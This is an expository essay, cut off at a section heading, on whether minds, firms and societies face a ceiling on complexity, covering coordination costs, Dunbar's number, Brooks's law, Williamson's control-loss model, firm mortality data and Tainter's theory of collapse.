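# Is There a Limit to How Complex a Mind or a Society Can Become Before It Fails?

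## What a complexity ceiling would be

A complexity ceiling is a level of complexity beyond which a given kind of system cannot keep working, even with ample resources. A society past its ceiling would fail even if it had plenty of food, fuel and money, and a mind past its ceiling would fail however much computing power it had. Writers have proposed such ceilings for bureaucracies, whole societies and, more speculatively, minds.

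A country would reach a complexity ceiling if it became so complex that every way of running it left it unable to complete projects it had the resources for. One way to run a country is to make its agencies clear each decision with every other agency it affects. With ten agencies, a new bridge needs a few signatures. With several thousand, the first approvals expire before the last ones arrive, and nobody ever builds the bridge, even though the country has the steel and the engineers. Hiring more officials makes the problem worse, because they have decisions of their own to clear.

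One hypothetical example is a mind that grows by adding memories, skills and goals, and checks each plan against everything it already believes and wants. Past a certain size, it always finds an objection to the plan it is considering, so it turns to a second plan, finds an objection to that too, and returns to the first. Faster processing only speeds up this cycle. Nobody has observed a mind fail in this way because it had grown too complex, and whether such a mind could exist is disputed.

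### Number, variety and interdependence

"Complexity" has no settled meaning. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a list of 31 definitions from the science journalist John Horgan, and quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who doubted that anyone could tell whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac. Modis treats complexity as a system's capacity to incorporate information, or roughly how hard the system is to describe. That measure is a poor guide to failure. A telephone directory takes many pages to write out, but it doesn't break down, because its entries don't interfere with each other.

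A more useful definition for this question has three components: how many parts a system has, how different they are, and how much each depends on the others. These often increase together, but a system can be high in one and low in another. A warehouse may hold a hundred thousand different products, none of which depends on any other. A long row of dominoes has many identical parts, but whether each one falls depends on its neighbour. A mechanical watch has far fewer parts than the warehouse has products, but they differ in shape and purpose, and most of them have to work for the watch to keep time.

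A limit on one component of complexity need not limit the others. Modis describes what the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls a "complexity catastrophe", in which adding links between a network's nodes beyond a certain density makes the network less able to adapt. This can happen even if the number of nodes stays the same. Such a network could still grow very large if each node were linked to only a few others. A claim that a system is too complex is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which component is too high.

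The number of parts in a system also depends on what counts as one part. A hospital can be counted as one part of a health service or as several thousand employees. The sensible unit is the one at which the supposed failure happens, which means people if the problem is reaching agreement and nerve cells if it is signalling.

### Dysfunction and madness

Dysfunction is a lasting failure to do what the system did when it was simpler. A tax office that once collected taxes well becomes dysfunctional if it loses that ability and still lacks it after people have noticed and tried to fix the problem. An office that never collected taxes well does not qualify, nor does one that now takes two weeks over a refund instead of one. A state that abolishes a tax has not failed either, because it chose to stop collecting it.

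Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics (the computer simulation of feedback in firms, cities and economies), described a pattern close to a complexity ceiling. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, he writes of governments that repeatedly attack a social problem and only make the symptoms worse, which he blames on a failure to understand how social systems behave over time. If he is right, these failures are persistent but perhaps curable, since lawmakers with better models might choose better programmes.

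The extreme form of dysfunction in a society is collapse, which the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, quoted in Butterick's *The collapse of complex societies*, defines as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". This definition does not specify a cause, so a collapse is not in itself evidence of a ceiling. Invasion or drought can bring down a society that was coping well with its own complexity. Anders Sandberg, who researches the long-term future, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that a civilisation's risk of collapse does not seem to rise with age, which suggests bad luck more than accumulating decay. Age is only a rough proxy for complexity, so his observation does not rule out a ceiling, but it is evidence against the idea that societies grow steadily more entangled until they fail.

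Madness is persistent dysfunction in a mind. The mind may hold contradictory goals, so that it undoes its own work. It may repeat the same steps without making progress, or be unable to act at all. Or it may lose contact with the facts, so that evidence no longer changes its beliefs.

Madness differs from ordinary error in that it persists. A chess player who overlooks a threat to her bishop loses it, sees what happened and plays on without it. A mad player, in this sense, would keep planning attacks with the captured bishop. Very complex minds might make many mistakes, some disastrous, and still learn from them.

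A clinical diagnosis is different from the failures just described. Psychiatrists diagnose human beings, by criteria that include distress and the duration of symptoms, and many of the conditions they treat leave a person's reasoning intact, as when someone with a severe fear of spiders runs a company. An artificial mind could fall into a permanent loop without suffering or matching any entry in a diagnostic manual. Evidence about psychiatric illness therefore bears on whether there is a ceiling only where the illness involves one of these failures and the brain's complexity is part of the cause.

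### Four claims that people run together

A physical limit is a restriction that the laws of nature place on everything. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gives as examples the speed of light and the impossibility of knowing a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time. He notes that any thinking machine will be subject to such laws, though he expects the limits for electronic machines to lie far beyond the biological and chemical limits of human brains. A physical limit does not by itself produce dysfunction. A mind the size of a planet would have to wait for its own signals, but it might still function properly.

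An optimum size is the size past which further growth costs more than it yields, though the system still works. The economist John Kay (2010) makes this kind of claim in *Barbarians at the gates of complexity*, writing that complexity breeds more complexity, with diminishing returns, until the costs of the increase exceed the benefits. In an invented example, each department of an organisation brings in 100 units of value, and the cost of running them all is the square of their number. The surplus is greatest at 50 departments, where the organisation brings in 5,000 and spends 2,500. A fifty-first department costs slightly more than it adds, but the organisation stays in surplus until it has 100. Even then, outside funding could keep it going. It would reach a ceiling only if no amount of money could keep the departments working.

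Many real complexity thresholds are specific to one design. *Unmanageable Organisations* (1978) lists symptoms that organisations show when size and complexity themselves become the basic internal causes of decline. It describes these symptoms as signs of coming fundamental changes, including decentralisation, fragmentation or still more centralisation. Decentralisation changes the design, so an organisation that decentralises and recovers had reached the limit of its old structure, and size was not its only problem. Sandberg reasons similarly about minds. He doubts that a galaxy's worth of intelligence would merge into one supermind, because he thinks that would be a very inefficient way to process information, and he expects large minds to divide their work into compartments. He objects to a particular architecture, and he also describes a future with minds of many sizes, some of them enormous.

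The strongest claim is that no possible design can exceed a certain level of complexity and still work. Only this claim would limit the complexity of all future minds, and it is much harder to support than the others. Even a thousand failed bureaucracies would not show that every untried arrangement would fail too. Supporting the claim requires a mechanism that would make every arrangement fail above that level, while a single working system above a proposed ceiling is enough to refute that ceiling.

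### Where the idea comes from

Anxiety about unmanageable systems was common in the 1970s. Roberto Vacca wrote *The Coming Dark Age* (1970) five years after a blackout across the East Coast of the United States. In a later foreword he warned of increasing, possibly fatal, risks unless people became dramatically better at managing large technological systems. He feared that complexity would outpace management, though management could in principle keep up. *Limits to Human Potential* (1976), by Mankind 2000 and the Union of International Associations, lists limits ranging from how much interaction people can tolerate to how useful hierarchy can be.

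The fullest statement came from SRI International. Schwartz led an SRI study for the National Science Foundation, *Assessment of future national and international problem areas* (1977). That autumn, The Futurist published *Forty-one Future Problems* (1977), a list by SRI researchers of little-noticed problems that might grow into major crises. The twenty-fifth entry concerns the limits to managing large, complex systems. The researchers argued that being able to create such systems does not mean being able to control them. They said people had joined small, comprehensible systems into "supersystems" that were very difficult to manage at all, let alone democratically. In the terms set out above, joining the systems raised interdependence, and could do so without adding any parts.

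Two months later, *The Limits to Complexity* (Elgin and Bushnell, 1977) took up the subject in the same magazine, drawing on a longer report the pair had produced for the SRI project. The article argues that as social systems become bigger, more complex and harder to comprehend, they tend to perform worse, become less open to democratic control and become more vulnerable to disruption at key points. Elgin and Bushnell thought that large bureaucracies might already be pressing against the "relative limits" of people's ability to manage them.

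Because this limit is relative to the ability of human managers, it could move if they acquired better methods. Pessimists also tend to leave out that, according to the SRI entry in The Futurist, large systems with many layers of backup give up some efficiency but are better able to survive. A fall in performance may therefore be a result of that protection and not a sign of approaching collapse. The emphasis on comprehension is reasonable for a bureaucracy, which people have to understand in order to run, but it applies poorly to minds, because humans would probably find a mind far more complex than their own baffling whether or not it worked.

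Later writers extended the question beyond bureaucracies. In 2016 Sandberg began a book called *Grand Futures*, whose draft had reached 1,400 pages by the time of the interview. It asks what limits a mature civilisation would meet if it survived its early dangers. Most of these limits are physical, such as how much energy and computation the universe allows, but Sandberg also asks how distant settlements could coordinate to keep common standards when a message takes a billion years to arrive. Walsh, arguing against runaway machine intelligence in the same year, suggested that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its own complexity, much as human groups seem to have a largest stable size. He saw no reason to think that humans are close to such a limit, and little reason to think that it must be far above human intelligence.

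### How to test a proposed ceiling

A proposed ceiling should explain what fails as complexity rises. Walsh's suggestion doesn't, because it rests on an analogy with group size, which doesn't show what would fail in a growing intelligence. Elgin and Bushnell do better by pointing to managers' failure to understand what they manage.

Whether a system has a complexity ceiling depends on how fast its need for attention grows with its size. Suppose a system has N parts and each can spare an amount of attention *a* for coordinating with the others, so the total supply is *a*N. If the need also grows in proportion to N, a system that copes when small will cope at any size. If the need grows as *c*N², where *c* is a constant, it overtakes the supply when N reaches *a*/*c*. Adding parts beyond that point cannot help, because each new part adds more to the need than to the supply. Elgin and Bushnell's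 "tend to decline" gives the direction of the trend but not its rate, which determines whether there is a ceiling.

Finally, a redesign can move the limit or remove it. In the same example, a better method of communication that halves *c* doubles the size at which the system fails, but the limit remains. A new structure in which the need grows only in proportion to N can remove the limit altogether. Reformers of an organisation often claim to have removed a limit that they have only moved. To establish a ceiling on every possible design, someone would have to show that no structure can slow the growth of the need enough to remove the limit.

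A complexity ceiling is hard to test for in societies and brains, because nobody can build the same country or brain at different sizes and compare them. Researchers can get closer to an experiment with artificial systems, by giving one task to language models of different sizes, or to groups with different numbers of AI agents, and seeing where performance falls. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can use that skill to answer questions or write computer code. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task in steps, using tools and some memory.

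## How the cost of coordination grows with the size of a group

A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. Each person can pair with n−1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Ten people make 45 pairs and 150 people make 11,175, so a group that grows 15-fold has almost 250 times as many pairs. The same formula applies to departments or AI agents.

As a group grows, each member has more people to keep up with but no more time to do it. Suppose every member of a club spends an hour a week keeping up with every other member, and has 40 hours a week to spare. In a club of ten, this takes nine hours of each member's week. In a club of 41, it takes all 40, which leaves no time for the club's activities. The club could not sustain a 42nd member, because she would bring 40 more hours but create 82 hours of work, 41 for her to keep up with the others and 41 for them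 to keep up with her.

The ceiling disappears if members no longer have to deal with every other member. In a tree of supervisors, each person except the head reports to one other person, so 150 people need only 149 links, and each newcomer adds one more. The head can supervise six people, who supervise 36, who supervise the remaining 107, so nobody needs more than six direct subordinates. Such a tree works only if most members can do their jobs without talking to each other directly.

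*A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* puts the pair count into a formula for output. A group of N people produces μN^β and spends λN² on coordination, where μ measures how productive people are, β how fast production rises with group size, and λ how much coordination costs. For β below 2, the difference is greatest at

N* = (μβ/2λ)^(1/(2−β))

With μ = 100, β = 1 and λ = 1, the best size is 50, as in the earlier example of an organisation with 50 departments. If the formula held for whole economies, large societies would break up into independent groups of size N*. They obviously don't, and the paper's explanation is that hierarchy lets them get round this limit on size.

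### Scalar stress

Scalar stress is the strain that a group's size puts on its decision-making. The anthropologist Gregory Johnson began *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (1982) with experiments in which small groups solved problems. Below six members, decisions improved as groups grew, and groups without a leader sometimes did better than groups with one. Leaders emerged most often in groups of six. Larger groups without leaders found it harder to agree, and their members were less satisfied.

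Johnson suspected that people in larger groups had more information to follow than they could handle, but admitted he couldn't really explain why the trouble started at six. He sketched a model in which a group can handle 15 pairs of members, the number in a group of six, and a larger group's performance is 15 divided by its number of pairs. A group of ten would perform a third as well as a group of six. He stressed that performance declines without collapsing completely, so the largest workable group depends on how bad a decision its members will accept. Six is therefore closer to an optimum than to a ceiling. Burgess and Dunbar (2024), in *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data*, found similar numbers among strangers editing the same page. Contention was greatest in groups of about eight, and regular teams had about four members.

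Many hunter-gatherer camps have far more than six people and no chief. Johnson explained this by suggesting that the units that have to agree are often families. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, rainy-season camps averaged about 15 people in two to six nuclear families. Dry-season camps had about 40 people, but their nuclear families joined into only three or four extended families.

Johnson tested whether the pair count predicts the number of serious disputes, which were mostly about meat, gifts, laziness and stinginess. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four disputes a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 people had one about every two weeks, or 7.59 times as many by his average. The larger camp would have had only 2.5 times as many if disputes rose in proportion to the number of people, but 7.44 times as many if they rose in proportion to the number of pairs of extended families.

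That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Johnson had data from only a handful of camps and estimated the number of families from average family size. The observed ratio could also be anything from 6.50 to 8.67, depending on whether the smaller camps had four disputes a year or three. Counting pairs of individuals predicts 6.33, which fits nearly as well. The data suggest that the number of disputes grows faster than the camp's population, but they don't show whether families or individuals are the relevant units.

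A group under scalar stress can split, as Johnson reports small societies commonly did, or appoint permanent leaders. It can also reach agreement within each family and then between families, so that only a few parties negotiate at each stage and nobody rules. Johnson called this a sequential hierarchy. In 12 groups in highland New Guinea, the largest political units had between 180 and 2,400 people but averaged only about four clans. He inferred this arrangement from the sizes of such groups and wrote that he did not know how it worked.

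There is some evidence that subdividing a group lets it grow. Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, recounts a comparison between two South American peoples. Yanomama villages split when they passed about 200 inhabitants, while Kayapó villages reached 600 to 800. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro attributed this difference to the Kayapó's nested social segments. Johnson also describes villages in central Brazil that had elaborate social groupings and almost constant ceremonies, where up to 1,400 people lived together for part of the year without a ruling class.

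It is risky to infer a society's structure from its size alone. *The Standard Model, the Maximalists and the Minimalists* applies Johnson's theory to the Trypillia mega-sites, enormous prehistoric settlements in eastern Europe. The paper argues that if people had occupied 500 houses at once, they would have needed four levels of decision-making. It considers this so improbable that it concludes the population must have been smaller. That conclusion may be right, but the argument assumes Johnson's theory, so it cannot count as evidence for the theory.

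### Dunbar's number

Dunbar's number, usually given as 150, is an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar derived it from the brains of other primates. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, argued that keeping track of relationships depends on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. For 36 genera of primates, he compared average group size, N, with the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain, C. The line that fitted best was

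log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

The human value of C is about 4.1, which gives a group of 147.8 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 100.2 to 231.1.

The human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend the line well beyond his data, a step he acknowledged was questionable. He then looked for human groups of the predicted size. In nine traditional societies with good census figures, villages or clans averaged 148.4 people. But traditional societies also had camps, averaging about 38 people, and tribes, averaging about 1,155, and Dunbar was looking for any level that matched, which made a match easier to find.

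Dunbar also calculated how much time such groups would need to maintain their bonds. Monkeys and apes do this by grooming each other, and the share of the day they spend on it rises in proportion to group size. Members of a group of 148 would have to groom for about 42% of the day, but primates can probably spare no more than about 20%. He proposed that language evolved as a faster substitute, since a speaker can address several people at once and keep working while she talks. If he is right, better communication has already raised the limit on the size of human groups once.

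Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's derivation with more data and with methods that account for similarities between related species. One set of methods gave average human group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals running from 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. The data were therefore compatible with anything from a household to a large village. They also objected that the calculation estimates an average, while people quote the result as a maximum. Dunbar had used averages deliberately, because he thought primate groups at their largest were already close to breaking up.

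In *The social brain hypothesis*, Dunbar (2024) replied that his critics had fitted one line to all primates when they should have used the line for apes, which gives a very different result. The critics had meanwhile tried a line-fitting method he recommended, and reported in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* (The Conversation) that it gave a human group size of 290 when fitted to all primates and 404 when fitted to monkeys and apes alone. Because the estimate ranges from 16 to 404 depending on the method, it cannot establish a limit on human groups.

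Direct counts of people's relationships are better evidence, because they don't depend on data about primate brains. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* gathers estimates from sources such as Christmas-card lists, phone records and wedding invitations. The averages range from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. But researchers must decide what counts as a relationship, and a wedding guest list also depends on the couple's budget. Dunbar also reports considerable variation between individuals.

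The Hutterites, who live in communal farming colonies in North America, are also often cited in support of the number. Alberti compared colonies that were about to split with the new colonies just afterwards, and put the critical threshold at 127 people, with a 95% interval of 122 to 132. This precision is misleading, because splitting a colony in half produces two much smaller ones whatever the reason for the split, so the method would find a threshold in any community that regularly splits. The Hutterites' own reason for splitting is more informative. According to Dunbar's 1993 paper, they find that peer pressure no longer controls behaviour in colonies much larger than 150, and they would rather split than create a police force. A larger colony might work well if it had one.

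*Social Physics* (2026) concludes that the size of people's social circles remains in dispute, but that time and attention are scarce and people have to divide them among their relationships. This limits how many people one person can know well, but does not by itself limit the size of a society. Someone with 150 friends and acquaintances can live in a city of ten million. The Swedish tax authority reorganised its offices to keep them below 150 people, and Lindenfors and colleagues point out that this implicitly assumes the employees have no friends or family outside work.

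The limit also depends on what each relationship demands. Six people making a decision together have to follow one another's arguments closely, but keeping in touch with an old acquaintance may take only a Christmas card. Johnson's limit of six and Dunbar's limit of 150 can therefore both be roughly right, because they apply to different activities.

### Brooks's law

Brooks's law is the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, stated it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He called it an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. New programmers need time to learn the project, and the colleagues who train them have less time for their own work. The team also has to divide the tasks again and do more testing. In an example from the book, quoted in Effectiviology's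 *Brooks' Law*, a manager who keeps adding people to a three-person project finishes later and with a worse product than if he had kept the original three and extended the deadline.

Communication also takes effort, which grows with the square of the number of programmers, according to *Brooks's Law*, an entry in The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Training takes time only once per recruit. It can make a project miss a deadline a month away, but a project with two years left may recover the time. Of the two, only communication implies a limit on team size.

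Tests of the idea have produced conflicting results. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argued that output in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and adapt, grows faster than the number of contributors. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study that found the same in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although the effect was weaker in those with more than 10.

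Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, suspected that unsuitable data explained much of the disagreement about how team size affects productivity. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, contains many copied, inactive and one-person projects, and most of its real teams are tiny. The researchers removed these unsuitable projects and sampled the rest across the full range of team sizes, from a few developers to more than a thousand. This left 201 projects with over 100,000 developers in total. Output per developer fell as teams grew, and changes in how developers worked on each other's code could explain the fall. The researchers also showed that an analysis without these precautions can wrongly suggest that larger teams make people more productive.

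A team can produce more in total even as output per person falls. If ten developers each write 100 lines a day and a hundred developers each write 40, the larger team still writes four times as much. Gote and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed within the previous 294 days as a team member. Open-source projects attract people who contribute once and leave, and counting them lowers the average even if they slow nobody down. The study is good evidence that large teams are less efficient per person, but it does not identify a size at which they stop working.

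*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* reports research in which projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from others. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, which he called a surgical team. Most contributors in such a project communicate only with the core developers, so the number of links between people grows much more slowly than the number of possible pairs.

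### What large institutions pay

The number of pairs limits the size of informal groups, in which everyone deals with everyone, but not the size of a state or a company, because these have levels of authority. Johnson estimated the population a hierarchy can hold as S × C^L, where S is the size of the basic unit, C is the number of units each official supervises, and L is the number of levels. With families of five and six units per official, nine levels are enough for 50 million people, and a tenth level raises the total to 300 million.

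The number of direct subordinates seems to stay small as organisations grow. Johnson cites a study of 52 organisations around Birmingham, England, with between 251 and 16,500 employees, whose chief executives averaged 6.08 direct subordinates. But the figure ranged from 2 to 14, and administrative units in late imperial China sometimes supervised as many as 24 others. The largest numbers occurred where officials did little except collect taxes, which suggests that simple work takes less supervision.

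Adding a level is not always easy. Johnson describes an early state on the Susiana Plain, in what is now Iran, whose rulers controlled only the territory within about 20 kilometres of their centre, the distance a person could walk there and back in a day. Subordinate centres could have extended their reach, but the state collapsed.

When hierarchy does work, it makes the group less equal. Leaders need some control over land, labour and goods to coordinate their use, and Johnson argues that this gives people in higher positions greater access to those resources. His data also suggest that officials make up a smaller share of the population in larger societies, which would leave a smaller fraction of people in control of more wealth. Everyone else loses direct contact with most of the people whose decisions affect them, and has to rely on each level to pass messages on accurately.

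## How orders and information are lost in tall hierarchies

A baker can buy flour from a miller, or she can buy the mill and employ the miller. If she buys the mill, she no longer has to compare flour prices and negotiate contracts, but she has to manage the mill. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, and people can avoid some of them by working under one manager's direction. He then asked why, in that case, one big firm does not carry out all production.

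Coase argued that firms stop growing mainly because management gets harder as they take on more. Each additional transaction costs more to organise, and the manager makes more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm. Coase expected management costs to rise faster when a firm's activities are far apart, differ from each other, or face frequent price changes, so the variety of its activities can limit a firm as well as their number.

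This is an argument for an optimum size, but Coase did not model what happens inside a large firm that makes it harder to manage.

### Williamson's model

Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed limits on firm size to control loss, the share of an instruction or report that disappears or changes as it passes through the levels of a hierarchy. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account of one chain, in which a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people redrew it, each working from the previous person's version.

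Williamson argued that orders and reports degrade in the same way even if everyone in the firm is honest and wants the same thing. The head of a growing firm also has a fixed amount of attention, so to learn about its new parts she must learn less about the old ones.

In his model, each manager supervises *s* people and the firm has *n* levels, including the head. The bottom level therefore has s^(n−1) workers, who do all the production. At each step down, a fraction *a* of the superior's intentions gets through. After n−1 steps, a^(n−1) of the head's intentions remain, and Williamson assumes that only this fraction of the workers' effort serves her aims. The firm's useful output is then

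s^(n−1) × a^(n−1) = (as)^(n−1)

Suppose each manager supervises six people and 90% of intentions survive each step. A firm with four levels has 216 workers at the bottom, and 73% of the head's intentions reach them. With seven levels, it has 46,656 workers at the bottom, and 53% reach them. Each new level still raises total output, multiplying it by 5.4 (0.9 × 6), but it multiplies the number of workers by six, so output per worker falls by a tenth.

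To find the most profitable size, the model needs wages and prices. Let bottom-level workers earn *w*, let each level earn *b* times as much as the level below, and let a unit of output be worth *v* after the cost of materials. Leaving out a very small term in the wage bill, profit is

v(as)^(n−1) − w × s^n/(s−b)

Profit is greatest where its slope with respect to *n* is zero, which gives

n* = 1 + ln[(w/v) × s/(s−b) × ln s/ln(as)] / ln a

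If workers earn 1, each level earns 1.5 times as much as the one below, and a unit of output is worth 2.5, the optimal number of levels, n*, is about 6.4. A firm can't have a fraction of a level, so its managers would have to choose between six and seven.

| Levels | Bottom-level workers | Intentions kept | Useful output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 216 | 73% | 157 | 106 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 66% | 850 | 398 |
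| 6 | 7,776 | 59% | 4,592 | 1,111 |
| 7 | 46,656 | 53% | 24,795 | −221 |

In the model, a firm does best with six levels. A seven-level firm loses money, but it produces more than five times as much as the six-level firm, and a subsidy of less than half a percent of its wage bill would cover the loss. The model therefore gives an optimum size but no point at which the firm breaks down.

Different assumptions could produce something closer to a ceiling. If managers supervised six people each and less than a sixth of their intentions survived each step, every new level would reduce total output. New levels could also reduce output if misdirected work did harm, as it might in a hospital or on a railway. If each hour of misdirected work destroyed as much as an hour of well-directed work produced, and *a* were 0.9, a firm with eight levels would do more harm than good, because less than half of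 its work would serve the head's aims. More money would not help unless the firm spent it on changing how it worked.

The optimum is also extremely sensitive to *a*. Halving the control loss, so that 95% of intentions survive each step instead of 90%, would in effect remove the limit. The most profitable firm in the same example would then have 13 levels and about 2.2 billion workers at the bottom, roughly a quarter of the world's population.

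### Whether the losses can be corrected

Losses accumulate from level to level only if nobody corrects them. Bartlett's volunteers each had a single version to work from, but a manager can visit the factory, read the original report or ask several people the same question. Suppose she needs a yes-or-no answer, and each subordinate passes it on correctly nine times out of ten. If she asks three and goes with the majority, she will be right 97% of the time, as long as their mistakes are independent. This triples the number of messages, but in Williamson's model such an improvement would make a large difference.

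Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think such measures only postpone failure. They argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its managers know too little about what is happening to find out what is wrong. They simulated a boss and a worker who exchange orders, questions and answers, each slightly distorted at random. A boss with poor information asks poor questions, and the answers leave her with even worse information. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. The other two runs collapsed when the researchers extended them.

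This result depends heavily on one assumption about how the quality of the boss's questions affects the quality of the worker's answers. In an earlier version, the two were proportional, and control varied but never collapsed. The collapses appeared when the researchers raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, so that poor questions produced disproportionately poor answers. Experiments on memory gave them reason to expect an effect of this kind, but not to choose 1.2 specifically. They acknowledge that the model is a gross simplification and doesn't prove anything. The model also contains only two people, so the organisation's size cannot cause the collapse, and if they are right, small firms will eventually fail too.

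Economists have disagreed since Williamson's paper about whether control loss limits the size of a firm. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, reviews several models that reach opposite conclusions. Martin Beckmann had already calculated in 1960 that the cost of managers' wages rises roughly in proportion to a firm's size, so wages would not limit its growth. In Yingyi Qian's model, managers choose how hard to monitor their subordinates, and profit keeps rising with size. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz concluded that the answer depends on how firms monitor people, and that control loss sets no limit if employees can't tell when a superior is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject that conclusion and cite a later paper that they say refutes it mathematically.

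In Goubko and Mishin's own model, whether a firm's growth has a limit depends on how much harder a manager's job becomes as her unit grows. In the model, the firm pays managers for this difficulty, so growth would have a limit if doubling a unit more than doubled its manager's pay. The studies Goubko and Mishin cite suggest that doubling a unit raises pay by only about 15 to 32%. On those figures, the model gives no reason to expect a limit, although pay in real firms also reflects bargaining and prestige.

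### Hierarchies that save effort

A hierarchy can also save time in running a large organisation. The economist Roy Radner compared managers to computer processors that share out a calculation. Suppose the head of a chain of 64 shops wants to know its total sales, and reading and adding each figure takes a minute. She would need 64 minutes to do this alone. If eight assistants each add up eight figures at the same time and she then adds up their subtotals, she has the answer in 16 minutes. With another level of assistants, the total for 512 shops would take 24 minutes, while one person would need more than eight hours.

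Adding levels to Radner's hierarchy slows it down but doesn't make it less accurate, because a subtotal contains everything the head needs to calculate the total. Many reports can't be added up like this. If the head wants to know why sales have fallen in one town, she has to rely on someone's summary of the reasons, which can leave out the important part. Control loss therefore depends on the kind of information as well as the number of levels.

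Luis Garicano, another economist, modelled hierarchy as a way of using expertise. Workers solve common problems themselves and refer harder ones to specialists, who refer the hardest to someone still more knowledgeable. This spares most workers from learning to handle rare problems and keeps experts from spending time on easy ones. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted such a model to data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers. They estimated that output was at least 30% higher than it would have been if lawyers in the same office had not divided their work by level of expertise. This estimate depends on the model being right, because the researchers did not test it by reorganising law firms.

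Garicano's and Williamson's models differ mainly in how much work depends on messages from the top. All of it does in Williamson's model, so each level reduces the value of everything the workers do, whereas workers in Garicano's model do most of their work without involving a superior. Suppose workers solve 90 problems out of 100, supervisors solve nine and the head solves one, and each solution loses a tenth of its value at every level it passes through. Garicano's three-level firm then keeps about 99% of the value of its work, while Williamson's keeps 81% with the same loss per level.

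Delegation protects a firm from control loss as long as workers already know what to do. It helps less when the head wants everyone to do something new, because the instruction has to pass through every level. A chain of shops may run for years with little direction and still struggle to introduce a new returns policy in every shop at once.

Better communication can make firms larger or smaller. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge them by making distant operations cheaper to manage. In a footnote, he added that the telephone also makes it cheaper to buy from other companies, so firms would shrink if that saving exceeded the saving on management. The same applies to email and video calls, which connect a manager to her suppliers as easily as to her staff.

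Computer systems that make managers' work more routine could also give a firm more managers and more levels. Goubko and Mishin found that the best number of subordinates per manager falls as managers' problems become more standardised. In their model, managers with less standard problems pass more of them upwards, which makes the middle levels less useful.

### Whether size kills firms

Large firms seem to suffer from some of the problems that these models describe. Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tested a broader version of Williamson's theory, which attributes inefficiency to distorted communication, weak incentives, managers who lose touch with outside pressures, and employees who feel little commitment. In data on 784 American manufacturing firms, he found that these problems were worse in larger firms and reduced growth and profitability, while economies of scale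 increased both. Because he compared different firms, the study does not show what happens to a single firm as it grows.

Evidence about the death of companies bears more directly on breakdown. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database used for the study, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. About half died within ten years. The risk of dying in any given year was lower in the first few years and roughly constant after that.

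A constant risk of death at every age is evidence against one theory the researchers considered, which is that companies accumulate rules and stale relationships until they can no longer adapt. If that were a common cause of death, old companies should die more often than young ones. But the study mainly tested age, and an old company can be small and simple. Daepp and colleagues' only finding on size is that companies that started larger tended to live longer. That is the opposite of what we would expect if a limit on size were widespread, but large companies may survive because they have more money to get through bad years.

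Most of these deaths were also not clear failures. Mergers and acquisitions were the most common cause, at 45.1%, while bankruptcy accounted for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. The 28% whose cause the database lists only as "other" may include some failures. When one company buys another, the smaller one often carries on inside the larger.

New companies also don't seem to be dying faster than they did in the mid-twentieth century. *On the Mortality of Companies* reports that American start-ups founded since 1994 have survived at higher rates than companies in data from 1947 to 1954. Part of the improvement may be due to differences between the data sources, but the figures give no sign that a more complicated economy has made companies shorter-lived.

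Growing too large may still cause firms to fail in ways that these studies can't detect. Managers who find their company hard to control may stop expanding, sell a division or let subsidiaries run themselves, so the firms most likely to fail from their size may never reach it. The evidence does show that firms can become very large without breaking down. Walmart employs about two million people, so any limit on a firm's workforce must be higher than that, at least for a retailer whose shops do similar work.

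## When added social complexity stops paying: collapse in past societies

Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse leaves the cause open, but in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) he also explained what usually causes it. He argued that societies become more complex to solve problems. Complexity here mainly means variety, such as more kinds of official, more specialised occupations and more institutions. In his account, each addition eventually achieves less than the one before, and a society that keeps adding anyway becomes too weak to survive a crisis.

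### Tainter's theory

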